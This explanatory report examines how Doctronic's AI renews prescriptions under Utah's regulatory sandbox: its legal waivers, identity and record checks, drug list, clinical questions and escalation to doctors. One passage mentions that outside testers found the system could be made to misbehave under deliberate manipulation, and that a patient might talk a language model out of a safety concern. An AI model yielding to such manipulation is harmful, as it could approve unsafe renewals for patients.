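# How Doctronic's AI decides and escalates prescription renewals in Utah

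## What Utah allowed and who is involved

Doctronic is a New York company that runs an AI health service. In December 2025 it began letting people in Utah use the service to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, if a clinician had already prescribed the drug and the dose and schedule stayed the same. Ordinarily only a licensed clinician can decide on a renewal. Utah allowed the software to do so through an October 2025 contract, which the state has published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for a year, and the company agreed to report its results every month. The plan has three phases, with less checking by doctors in each successive phase.

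In phase one, a human doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The directors of the two state offices that supervise the pilot confirmed this in April 2026 in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Doctors were still reviewing all the orders in July, according to an Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026).

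Much of the coverage gave the impression that no doctor was involved. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) described the prescriptions as coming from "a bot rather than a doctor". The phrase "without physician involvement" appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and, as late as April, in the abstract of *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), a Viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) opened with "no doctor required" and reported further down that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. The state added to the confusion. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described an "autonomous" system and the first AI "to legally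 prescribe routine refills", without mentioning the doctors' review. The system was supposed to become autonomous later, if the early results were good enough.

### How a renewal ordinarily works

If a doctor prescribes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, as 90 daily tablets with three refills, the patient can collect four bottles over about a year. The last three are refills, which the pharmacist dispenses under the original order without a new prescribing decision. After the fourth bottle, the pharmacist needs a new authorization, called a renewal, from someone with the power to prescribe. Doctronic's system handles renewals, but most people call both a refill, as do many documents about the pilot, including the contract.

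Pharmacists are often the first to notice an expired prescription. In Schedule B of the agreement, which is Doctronic's proposal to the state, the company describes patients who ask for a refill at the counter without knowing that their prescription has expired, and pharmacists who must then try to get a new one from the prescriber's office. The prescriber does not have to be a physician, because Utah has extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists.

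The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, argues that renewal requests commonly wait in a queue and that a covering clinician, who stands in for the patient's own, approves them with little individual review of recent laboratory results, vital signs or changes in health. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew without contacting the patient, or work through a standard set of questions. Both the state and Doctronic have a stake in the pilot, and the memorandum concedes that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. The comparison still matters for the rest of this report, because a careful yearly consultation would be a much higher standard for the AI than a quick approval in a queue.

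Utah already allows one exception to the rule that a prescriber must decide. Without the prescriber's authorization, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is currently taking and the pharmacy has on file. (Controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, fall under special rules because of the risk of abuse.) The emergency supply lasts 30 days or matches the quantity last dispensed. In a memorandum, the Office of AI Policy treats this as a precedent for renewing on limited information, but it acknowledges that a pharmacist has advantages the software lacks, such as talking with the patient face to face and perhaps remembering them. The emergency refill is also a temporary measure for someone about to run out, while Doctronic's renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days and can be repeated up to a limit.

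### The company and the two state offices

Matt Pavelle, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, founded Doctronic in 2023. Its main product is a free chatbot for health questions. By the time of the 2025 proposal, the company counted more than 14 million chats. It also sold $39 video visits with doctors through a network that included more than 100 physicians in Utah. In the pilot, a case that the AI does not resolve goes to a doctor from Doctronic's network, who may never have met the patient.

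Doctronic approached Utah first. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the state appealed to the company partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox" of any state (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

Two parts of Utah's Department of Commerce signed for the state. The Office of AI Policy, under its director Zach Boyd, runs the sandbox and supervises the pilot. It dates from 2024 and regulates no profession. The Division of Professional Licensing, under Mark Steinagel, administers and enforces all the licensing laws in Title 58 of the Utah Code, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a later state contract with another company. Only the licensing division can decline to enforce those laws, so the Office of AI Policy could not have made this deal alone. The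 Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the division, was not a party, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot.

### The sandbox law

In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes a rule for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to see what happens. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created Utah's version. A company that thinks a state rule hinders its AI product can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets it use the product despite the rule. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the rule may actually prohibit the product or may just be ambiguous. In either case, the applicant argues that legislators, who wrote the rule before the technology existed, probably never meant to block this use of it.

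The rule still applies to everyone else. The legislature or the agency that made the rule would have to change it, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes gathering evidence for such changes as the main reason for these agreements.

To get one, a company has to show that it has the expertise and the money to run the test, that it can monitor the risks, and that the test is suitably small. It also has to show "potential substantial consumer benefits" that may outweigh the risks. The agreement must then spell out how far the company may use the AI, what safeguards it must keep, which rules the state relaxes, what the company has to tell consumers, and what it has to report. While the agreement lasts the office must audit the company regularly. It can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A first agreement can run for no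 more than twelve months. (The legislature amended and renumbered the act in 2026, so some section numbers in Doctronic's agreement no longer match the current code.)

The words "potential" and "may" leave that test of benefits open to criticism. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the service started, and that officials were mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith". The act does not require such data in advance. A legislature that sets up a sandbox to produce evidence could hardly require all of it beforehand, but this means that the evidence comes from the first patients, and the case for starting anyway depends heavily on the doctors who check each renewal in phase one.

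### What Schedule A permits and what it waives

Schedule A of the agreement allows Doctronic, for twelve months, to use its AI to authorize renewals of Utah residents' verified prescriptions and send the authorizations to pharmacists licensed in the state. The drug must be on the list in Schedule C. Under Schedule B, the system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The permission does not cover Doctronic's other services, such as its chatbot and video visits, which remain under the ordinary rules.

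The permission alone would leave Doctronic open to enforcement, because state law still allows only licensed people to prescribe. The licensing division therefore also makes a set of promises not to take enforcement action.

The first promise protects the company. Utah's general licensing statute classifies practicing a licensed profession without a license as "unlawful conduct". The division will not take action against Doctronic on that ground for using its AI to authorize these renewals, as long as the company abides by the agreement. The promise would not cover using the same system to renew a drug that is not on the approved list.

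A second promise deals with telehealth, meaning care at a distance. Utah's telehealth law puts duties on the provider and assumes that the provider is a person. The state's solution was to hold the AI to those duties and then say what would count as meeting them:

- If the AI follows the sequence of checks and questions in Schedule B, it counts as having taken and documented the patient's history. The state also treats it as complying with a provision that limits prescribing on the basis of a patient-generated medical history.
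- If it follows the escalation rules in the same schedule, it counts as meeting the duty to know the medical resources near the patient well enough to make referrals.
- It does not have to create and keep a medical record for the patient, which a human telehealth provider must do. Doctronic does promise in Schedule B to log every decision point and keep the log available for review.

The remaining promise protects doctors. Every renewal goes out under the name of a licensed physician, so that a licensed practitioner is still formally issuing the order. Once the software is deciding alone, this puts the doctor in an odd position: the prescription bears a name whose owner may never have looked at it. That could ordinarily bring professional discipline. For these doctors the division will forgo enforcement of the rules on unlawful conduct and also those on *unprofessional* conduct, which is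 broader relief than the company gets. (Two of the citations in this clause refer to Title 59, Utah's tax code, where the links underneath lead to Title 58. Somebody mistyped.)

The relief applies only if the doctor does nothing beyond serving as the named prescriber and does not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider. A doctor who takes over an escalated case and talks to the patient is therefore subject to the usual rules. The clause is less clear about a doctor in phase one, who reads the file and approves the renewal without speaking to anyone. On the most natural reading, that doctor gets no special protection, because reviewing the file goes beyond being the named prescriber. The doctor may not need protection, though, since reviewing and signing a renewal is ordinary medical work for a licensed physician. The clause seems to be written for the later phases,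 when a renewal can be issued before any doctor has read it.

All of this concerns enforcement by one state agency. Doctronic remains subject to every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify, and the agreement specifically preserves the laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure to users. A patient harmed by the system can still sue, and so can the state, except for its licensing division. The Office of AI Policy also maintains that its pilots do not change the powers of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software.

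Under the text of the agreement, Utah has not given Doctronic's AI a medical license. Doctronic holds a revocable promise that covers one task, and it cannot transfer that promise without the state's written consent. The office also denies that Utah has licensed a machine, but Bressman thinks it has, "whether or not we want to call it that." He is talking about function, and he has a point about the plan's final phase, in which software would make most renewal decisions without a doctor looking at them first.

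The contract lets Boyd amend Schedule B in writing, after consulting the licensing division, without a new agreement. This helps explain why the service has not always matched the October 2025 text, which describes the original design. Some of its terms have changed since.

### From signature to announcement

Boyd and Pavelle signed on 23 October 2025. Steinagel's signature is dated 24 October, and the twelve months began on that date. The published file is headed "Draft Agreement", although it has all three signatures.

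Patients could first use the service in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Nolan and Axios, both writing in early January, also put the start in December. About seven weeks of the term had passed by the mid-December launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy avoided this in its later agreement with Nolla Health, which treats acne, by starting the term on the day the company makes its AI available to customers.

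The Department of Commerce announced the program on 6 January 2026, about three weeks after it went live, which probably explains why sources give conflicting dates. The Associated Press later wrote of a January launch, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in its letter of 20 April, dated the agreement itself to 6 January. The signatures and the reports from early January rule out both dates.

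### The path of a request

Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes how patients used the portal in January 2026. They confirmed that they were in Utah, entered the drug and chose a pharmacy in the state, then uploaded an identity document and a selfie and paid $4. The system looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks the patient about the drug and their medical history. If it finds no problem, it recommends the renewal, which in phase one a doctor must approve before the order goes to the pharmacy. If it finds a problem, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist who receives the order can send it back to a doctor.

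## Checks a request must pass before the clinical questions

Before its AI asks about a patient's health, Doctronic has to find out who the patient is, where they are and what a clinician has already prescribed. The company described its plan for these checks in Schedule B of the October 2025 agreement. Some steps had changed by the time patients could use the service, and a few seem to have changed again since.

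### Disclosure and consent

The first thing a patient should see is a notice. Under the agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, Doctronic must show it when someone asks for a renewal, before the AI takes the request any further. The notice has to include:

- Doctronic's name and contact details
- a statement that the user is dealing with generative AI
- a precise account of how the company will use and share the user's data, including the conversation itself
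- a phone number or web address for complaints to the Office of AI Policy

Users must acknowledge the notice before they can continue. Doctronic also promised in Schedule B that patients would consent to take part, which requires more than acknowledging a notice. In July 2026, the live service showed the notice together with a patient agreement and terms of use, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026).

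The required notice does not have to include whether a doctor will read the patient's request, and Doctronic gave conflicting answers. On its Utah entry page in July 2026, Doctronic told users it would pull up their medications "to have a doctor review them". In its program description, updated on 23 July, it wrote that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal". The pilot was still in phase one that month, which required a doctor to approve each renewal.

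Doctronic also promised in July never to sell patients' data or use it to train AI models. The agreement already forbids selling the data, even with names removed. But in Schedule B the company had planned "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". Both statements could be true if only summary results feed into the training, but a precise notice would have to explain that.

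### Location and account

Schedule A covers renewals for Utah residents, but Schedule B contains no check on where the patient is. Doctronic added one, and by July 2026 it was using what it called "multi-layer geolocation" on every request. It did not explain the layers, but geolocation usually means estimating a device's position from its internet address or a phone's location signal.

The location check tests whether a patient is in Utah, not whether they live there. A Salt Lake City resident on holiday in Nevada should fail it, and a skier visiting from Colorado should pass, although the agreement does not cover the skier. Doctronic restricts the program to Utah residents and might notice an out-of-state address on an identity document, but its July description mentions no separate residence check.

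The live service requires a pharmacy in Utah, which looks stricter than the agreement. Under the agreement, a mail-order pharmacy outside Utah might qualify if its pharmacist held a Utah license.

Doctronic's chatbot is anonymous by default, but a patient who wants a renewal must next register for an account, which in July 2026 involved connecting an email address. In Schedule B, the company worried that patients might open several accounts to get several renewals. An email address does little to prevent this because one person can have several, but the identity check ties each account to one person.

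### Identity

Doctronic promised to verify patients' identities through a partner that complies with "NIST IAL2", and named CLEAR and ID.me as the likely candidates. IAL2 is the second of three "identity assurance levels" in guidelines on proving who someone is online, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

At that level the verifier collects evidence of identity, such as a passport or driver's license. It then confirms that the evidence is genuine, that the details match a reliable record, and that the applicant is the person the evidence describes. Verifiers working remotely often do the last check by comparing a selfie with the photograph on the license. The third level adds a trained person who deals with the applicant directly.

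The live service appears to follow this pattern. In January 2026 it typically checked the patient's identity document and selfie against existing records, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). By July, Doctronic was repeating the identity check for each request. The company described it only as "a quick, secure check" and didn't name the partner or the identity assurance level. IAL2 is therefore plausible but not established.

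Under the agreement, the AI refers the patient to technical support if the check fails, if it cannot match the name on the prescription to the patient, or if it cannot make out the prescription's details. It politely explains that it is unable to help and gives an email address. For example, if a woman changed her surname when she married and her bottle still has the old one, her request would end there. She would not be transferred to a doctor automatically, though she could still ask for one.

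The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a different answer in its FAQ as of October 2026. It listed a mismatch in the patient's identity or record among the reasons an AI tool stops and hands the case "to a person". That answer covers several companies' prescribing pilots, and the office does not include it among its changes to Doctronic's contract, so it is probably a loose summary. "A person" could also mean someone in technical support.

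### Finding the prescription

In the October 2025 design, the patient then photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle, showing the drug, dose and prescribing information. Image recognition software reads the photograph and compares the name on it with the identity the partner verified. After this check, Doctronic queries Surescripts for a more recent prescription.

Surescripts is a private company whose network connects prescribers' software, pharmacies and the firms that process drug claims for insurers. The network carries electronic prescriptions to pharmacies and can also supply a patient's medication history. To request a history, the prescriber's software sends identifying details such as the patient's name and date of birth. Surescripts looks for matching records from pharmacies and claims processors and returns a list of drugs, with strengths, quantities and dates. The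 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), in its memorandum of 6 May, called this list a "fill record", in contrast to the "clinical narrative" in a doctor's own files, which the system generally lacks.

Under Schedule B, a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule sends the case to a provider licensed in Utah. For example, if a patient photographs a bottle of 10 mg lisinopril but their doctor raised the dose to 20 mg last month, renewing what is on the bottle would undo the doctor's decision. This outcome is more generous than the one for a failed name match. I think the difference is sensible in principle, because a doctor can decide which dose is right but may be no better than the software at telling whose bottle is in a photograph.

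Schedule B does not cover cases where Surescripts returns nothing. Conflicting information is one of the general triggers for escalation, and a real bottle with no matching record might count as a conflict. Oskowitz told The Salt Lake Tribune that the database Doctronic uses is connected to about 95% of pharmacies (*Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions*, 2026). That figure does not measure the share of patients who have a complete record.

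The live service no longer seems to ask for the photograph. In January 2026, according to Medical Economics, Doctronic pulled up the patient's existing prescriptions and highlighted the ones it might renew. In August 2026, Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* described a similar process, in which the patient selects a medication and the company will "instantly verify" the prescription. Neither account mentions a bottle or label, though Doctronic may still ask for a photograph in some cases.

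This is easier for patients, and a pharmacy record is harder to fake than a label. But the original design had two sources to compare, and the photograph showed what the patient had at home. With only the record, errors and gaps are harder to spot, and the system depends more on the patient to notice them. The identity check also matters more, because an impostor who passed it could see somebody else's drug list. The Office of AI Policy does not mention the switch in its published list of contract changes.

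An Axios reporter tried the service in Salt Lake City in early January. The system refused to renew a normally eligible drug and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription and in the end declined another refill. Axios did not report why the system refused, but a pharmacy record would show a recent refill.

### The fee

In the agreement, Doctronic promised not to charge for the account, the identity check or the prescription check. According to Medical Economics, the company said its $4 fee covered verifying identity and retrieving medical records while the program was getting started. The agreement does not forbid charging for the renewal itself, so the fee may be allowed, but Doctronic was using it to recover the same costs it had promised to bear.

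Doctronic may also have changed when it takes payment. According to Healthesystems, patients in January paid before Doctronic looked for a prescription history. In the August description, the company takes payment after approving the renewal.

The current price is unclear. Doctronic's July entry page listed a $4 fee and a limit of one renewal per request, so a patient with three drugs would have paid $12. Renewals were free in the description updated on 23 July, but the August description lists $4 again. Doctronic probably failed to update one of these sources. The price of the drug is always separate.

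### What is on the drug list

A genuine prescription also has to be for a drug on the list in Schedule C. If it is not, the live service offers the patient a doctor instead. The October 2025 list has 192 entries in nine classes:

| Class | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | ibuprofen, prednisone, albuterol for asthma, cetirizine for allergies |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | lisinopril, atorvastatin, spironolactone |
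| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | omeprazole, ondansetron for nausea, vitamin D |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | sertraline, donepezil for dementia, rizatriptan for migraine |
| Women's health | 15 | birth control pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid |
| Eyes | 8 | latanoprost for glaucoma |
| Men's health | 7 | finasteride, tamsulosin, sildenafil |
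| Blood thinners | 5 | apixaban, clopidogrel, aspirin |

News reports put the number of drugs at 190, 191 or 192. As of March 2026, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* listed 191 drugs but gave a total of 190, which left out the lidocaine patch.

The limit on repeat renewals varies by drug, "based on the accepted standard of care", and a patient who reaches it needs a visit with a Utah clinician, in person or by video. The agreement does not give the limit for any drug. In April 2026 the state told the Medical Board in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician must evaluate patients "at regular intervals", but it did not specify the intervals. A patient who takes lisinopril therefore cannot tell from these documents how many times the AI may renew it.

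### What the list leaves out

The agreement excludes controlled substances. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy added, on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that "hard stops" prevented the system from dispensing them without authorization.

The exclusion of injectable drugs comes from the company, not from the wording of the contract. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic "took all injectables off" for safety and hoped to add some diabetes and weight-loss drugs later. However, Schedule C includes medroxyprogesterone as a contraceptive, and the contraceptive form of that drug is an injection, Depo-Provera. Doctronic printed that brand name in its March list, above a note that injectables are excluded. The software may well block the injection even though the published list includes it.

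Doctronic also describes the drugs as maintenance medications, which people take continuously for a lasting condition. Most are, but the list includes cough remedies and ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller. The shortest renewal in the pilot is 30 days, while the US prescribing information for ketorolac limits treatment to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage.

A doctor in phase one should catch a request like that. But it illustrates a worry that Michelle McOmber, who runs the Utah Medical Association, raised with The Salt Lake Tribune about how the AI would know that a prescription was only meant to be temporary. The state later recognized this problem for short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and proposed in its May memorandum that the AI should never renew them by itself.

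### The two removals

Before the launch, the state had clinicians and pharmacists review the list and removed several drugs on their advice. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards later objected to some that remained. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the Medical Board, pointed to the blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

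The state kept the blood thinners on the list and proposed extra screening for them. Flecainide, the only drug on the list for an irregular heartbeat, can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. In the May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing it, and the state had done so by mid-July.

The second drug removed was a headache tablet that combines butalbital with acetaminophen and caffeine. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a sedative that can cause dependence. Federal rules have long exempted this combination from the usual controls, so it could be on a list that excluded controlled drugs. But the state had also promised on its web page about the pilot that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances", and butalbital was still on Doctronic's list in March 2026.

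By October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that both drugs had been removed. It gave no date or reason for removing butalbital. Undated slides from the State of Utah mention only one removal, which suggests that flecainide was removed first.

### Drugs that need blood tests

The claim that the list excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring" is wrong as worded. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made it in the May memorandum, and Medical Economics had reported the same thing in January.

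The memorandum has the clearest evidence that some of the drugs require laboratory tests. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, the office proposed a basic metabolic panel, a blood test that covers kidney function and salts such as sodium and potassium. The result would have to be on file within 30 days of the first renewal. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office wanted current laboratory values before the system could release a renewal. Doctronic's proposal also has the AI ask whether patients have completed "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", which suggests that at least some of the drugs require them.

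The standard US prescribing information for other drugs on the list agrees:

- **Levothyroxine:** a patient on a stable dose should have a check, including a thyroid blood test, every 6 to 12 months. The dose depends on the result.
- **Spironolactone:** doctors should measure potassium within a week of starting the drug or raising the dose, and regularly afterward, because it can push potassium dangerously high.
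- **Chlorthalidone:** patients need periodic tests of their blood salts.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, told the Medical Board in June, as a general point, that a renewal decision may require laboratory monitoring.

The state may have meant only drugs that need closer blood testing, such as warfarin, lithium, methotrexate and digoxin. The list does omit those four, so this narrower claim would be easier to defend. A drug that needs a yearly test can be safe to renew for 90 days if the patient had the test last month, but somebody has to know about the test. The office used the supposed exclusion to argue that compulsory access to medical records would add only a little safety. That argument is weaker if levothyroxine and spironolactone are on the list.

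### Painkillers

The program includes some pain medications. Schedule C lists pain as a use for 13 drugs, including ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and the lidocaine patch, and Doctronic's list from March has a section called "Pain & Inflammation". Healthesystems, which read the contract, correctly reported this in January. Axios incorrectly reported that the program excludes painkillers, and Medical Economics that it excludes pain medications.

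The reporters were probably thinking of opioids, which are excluded as controlled substances. *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills*, an article on a pain news site, was more accurate in reporting that the strongest pain relievers available were prescription-strength acetaminophen and anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen. It also said that drugs for chronic conditions like diabetes were unavailable. Insulin, which is injected, is unavailable, but the list includes eight diabetes drugs that patients take as tablets.

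## The clinical questions and the decision to renew

After confirming the patient's identity and medications, the system asks about their health in a chat. In Schedule B of the October 2025 agreement, Doctronic planned this chat as an eight-part assessment that would mirror a licensed physician's decision-making. In April 2026, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the Medical Board that the AI must carry out the assessment in every phase of the pilot, including the last, when doctors will review only a sample of renewals.

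### The eight parts of the assessment

Schedule B names the topic of each part but does not list the questions or the answers that lead to a renewal. The answers below are therefore illustrations, based on ordinary medical practice and the standard US prescribing information for drugs on the list. Doctronic's software may treat some answers differently.

The assessment starts with the drug's exact name, its dose, how often the patient takes it and how, such as by mouth or inhaler. An answer that matches the pharmacy record supports renewal. Taking half a tablet because a doctor said to over the phone counts against renewal, since the AI may only continue the dose on record. A drug's name can also be ambiguous. Schedule C lists only "Metoprolol", a drug for high blood pressure that comes in one form patients take once a day and another they usually take twice.

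The next question is why the patient takes the drug. Schedule C gives one or two conditions for each entry. It lists bupropion for anxiety or depression and for quitting smoking. Someone with recurring depression may need it for years, which supports a renewal. A course for quitting smoking usually lasts 7 to 12 weeks, so a patient who gave up cigarettes last year has probably finished treatment.

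The AI then has to evaluate whether the drug is working. For a blood pressure drug, normal readings at home would support a renewal, while high ones would count against it because the software cannot raise the dose or switch the drug. A patient's judgment can be unreliable. Someone with asthma might report that albuterol, which opens the airways during an attack, works every time. But if they need it every day, their asthma is poorly controlled and they probably need a different treatment.

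The safety questions cover new side effects and changes in how the patient responds to the drug. An answer of "none" supports renewal. New muscle pain or weakness in a patient taking atorvastatin for cholesterol would count against renewal, because drugs of this type occasionally cause severe muscle damage.

The AI checks for interactions with everything else the patient takes, including supplements. Sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, for chest pain, are both on the drug list. Either could be reasonable to renew by itself, but together they can make blood pressure fall dangerously, so a patient who takes one should not get the other.

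The questions about recent changes cover chronic conditions, new medical events and laboratory tests. A year without new medical problems and an up-to-date test support a renewal. A hospital stay, a pregnancy or newly diagnosed kidney disease can make a drug unsuitable even if it was fine six months earlier. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave the example of a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant in the same class as sertraline, a class of drugs that can trigger mania.

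The wording on laboratory tests refers to their "completion" but does not mention results. A patient taking spironolactone could truthfully answer that they had a blood test last week without knowing that it showed a dangerous level of potassium. The deployed system does at least act on some missing tests. The need for new laboratory work was one reason the AI passed cases to doctors, according to *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, a news item from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists.

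The seventh question is about allergies. Having no new allergies supports a renewal, while hives or swelling after a dose counts strongly against it. An allergy to a related substance can also matter. For example, according to its prescribing information, the painkiller celecoxib should not be given to people who have had allergic reactions to sulfonamides, a group that includes some antibiotics. The AI also has to tell allergies from side effects, because many patients call an upset stomach an allergy.

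The final part is a targeted review of the condition's symptoms and the drug's side effects. It overlaps with the earlier questions, which may be useful because people sometimes deny having problems until someone asks about a particular one. A patient with heart failure might be happy with furosemide, which removes excess fluid. But if they have also started waking up breathless, or have gained several pounds in a few days, the fluid is probably building up again.

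Schedule B has no separate part on adherence, meaning whether patients take the drug as prescribed, but the live service seems to have added one. Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that the chatbot's structured questionnaire covered adherence, symptoms, side effects, changes in health and other medicines. Asking about adherence is useful because a patient who stopped taking a drug four months ago would be restarting it, and any good blood pressure readings since then would not be evidence that it works.

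### How the answers become a decision

Under Schedule B, the AI applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to the answers to determine whether a renewal is appropriate. Cases that fall outside the guidelines, or are too complex or worrying, go to a doctor. Doctronic does not name the guidelines. The guidelines doctors use are seldom precise enough to run as software. For example, a guideline might include checking that the patient tolerates the drug, but someone then has to decide whether "a bit dizzy some mornings" counts as tolerating it.

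A language model can make that sort of judgement. In March 2026, Managed Healthcare Executive described Doctronic's system as based on a large language model, a program that learns to interpret and write language from large amounts of text. Unlike a tick-box form, such a model can handle answers in the patient's own words. It can also misinterpret them, and it may interpret the same answer differently at different times.

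Doctronic calls its design "multi-agent". An agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that does a particular job. For example, one might take the patient's history while another reviews their medicines. By July 2026, Doctronic was advertising more than 100 specialized agents across its whole health platform. It has not explained how many work on a renewal, what each one does or what happens if their outputs conflict. If the agents share an underlying model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence that a decision is right than agreement among independent reviewers.

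The same problem could affect another check in Schedule B, in which a language model "judge" reviews every patient interaction. Schedule B does not specify whether the review happens before or after the prescription goes out.

Doctronic screens for interactions, allergies and contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe) using First Databank, according to its July description. Schedule B does not mention this commercial drug database. Software of this kind typically looks up each pair of drugs on the patient's list, checks the requested drug against known allergies and conditions, and returns any conflicts with a severity grade. Experts have already entered the conflict between sildenafil and nitroglycerin, for example, so the software can find it without calculating the drugs' effect on blood pressure. The same list should produce the same warnings every time. Pavelle told Fierce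 Healthcare that the system checks for interactions on every renewal, including when patients come back for a second or third drug.

Someone still has to decide which warnings should stop a renewal. Drug databases produce many minor warnings, and doctors override a large share of them. If Doctronic's system stopped for every warning, few patients who take several medicines would get an automatic renewal, but if it stopped only for the most serious ones, it would approve some risky renewals. Medical Economics reported that the AI must escalate when it detects a potential interaction, which suggests a low cutoff for severity, but Doctronic has not published one.

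A few other parts of the process are clearly fixed rules, such as the drug list, the ban on changing the dose and the "hard stops" for controlled drugs. Fixed rules are particularly useful against manipulation, because a determined patient might talk a language model out of a concern, but arguing has no effect on a separate program that checks a list. Around March 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately try to make the system misbehave, though it judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

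The state's May proposal for blood thinners is the clearest public example of a fixed rule for clinical answers. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about:

- signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, blood in the urine or coughing up blood
- neurological signs that could mean bleeding inside the skull
- newly started drugs that add to the risk, such as aspirin or ibuprofen
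- recent or planned invasive procedures

A single yes would send the case to a doctor. A language model might still have to recognize the yes, but it could not dismiss the bruise as trivial. The office also wanted Doctronic to document that it had put these safeguards in place, which suggests the state did not already have such documentation.

For most of the other drugs, the public documents do not show whether the language model only collects answers for rules to act on or also weighs them and decides. The main danger in only collecting answers is that the model misreads one, but a model that also decides could read every answer correctly and still reach a bad conclusion. Schedule B suggests that the model decides, since Doctronic wrote there that its AI "has been trained on established medical protocols" and will make the determinations.

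Oskowitz has argued that the AI does this job better than doctors because a doctor will not run all the same checks, according to Medical Economics, citing Politico. That is plausible when the comparison is with a covering clinician who hurriedly approves a queue of requests. Covering eight topics and searching a database for every renewal would be more than many patients get now. But the checks are useful only if they lead to good decisions.

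### What outsiders cannot check

Doctronic has not published which language model it uses, the full set of questions for any drug or the numbers used in its decisions. Schedule B mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for clinical complexity but gives none. In January 2026, Healthesystems said that the company's website did not explain which clinical factors it evaluated. The July description added little beyond a promise of the same kinds of questions a physician would ask.

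The state should see more than the public does, because the agreement requires Doctronic's monthly reports to include excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with identifying details removed. The agreement also makes the company's application a protected record, so anything in it beyond the published proposal may stay private.

An outside doctor therefore cannot run a test case through the same questions to check the AI's decision. If a renewal goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI failed to ask something, misread the answer or applied too loose a threshold. Doctronic has some reason for secrecy, since competitors could copy its questions and patients could learn which answers get them a drug. Patients have less reason to lie when the list excludes opioids and stimulants, because few people would do so to get blood pressure tablets.

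The thresholds can also change. After doctors reviewing the cases judged some escalations overly cautious, Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. He did not explain what tuning involves. It could mean moving a cutoff, rewriting the model's instructions or retraining it. Results from before such a change would apply to an earlier version of the system, and Doctronic has published no version history.

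In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that there were no plans to evaluate the program independently or publish the company's own findings. The state has since published early results, in May, and started an independent review. But those results are mostly rates of approval and agreement, so outsiders cannot infer the clinical questions or thresholds from them.

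### After an approval

In phase one, a doctor must approve a renewal before Doctronic sends it to the patient's chosen pharmacy as a standard electronic prescription. In the later phases, renewals would go directly to the pharmacy.

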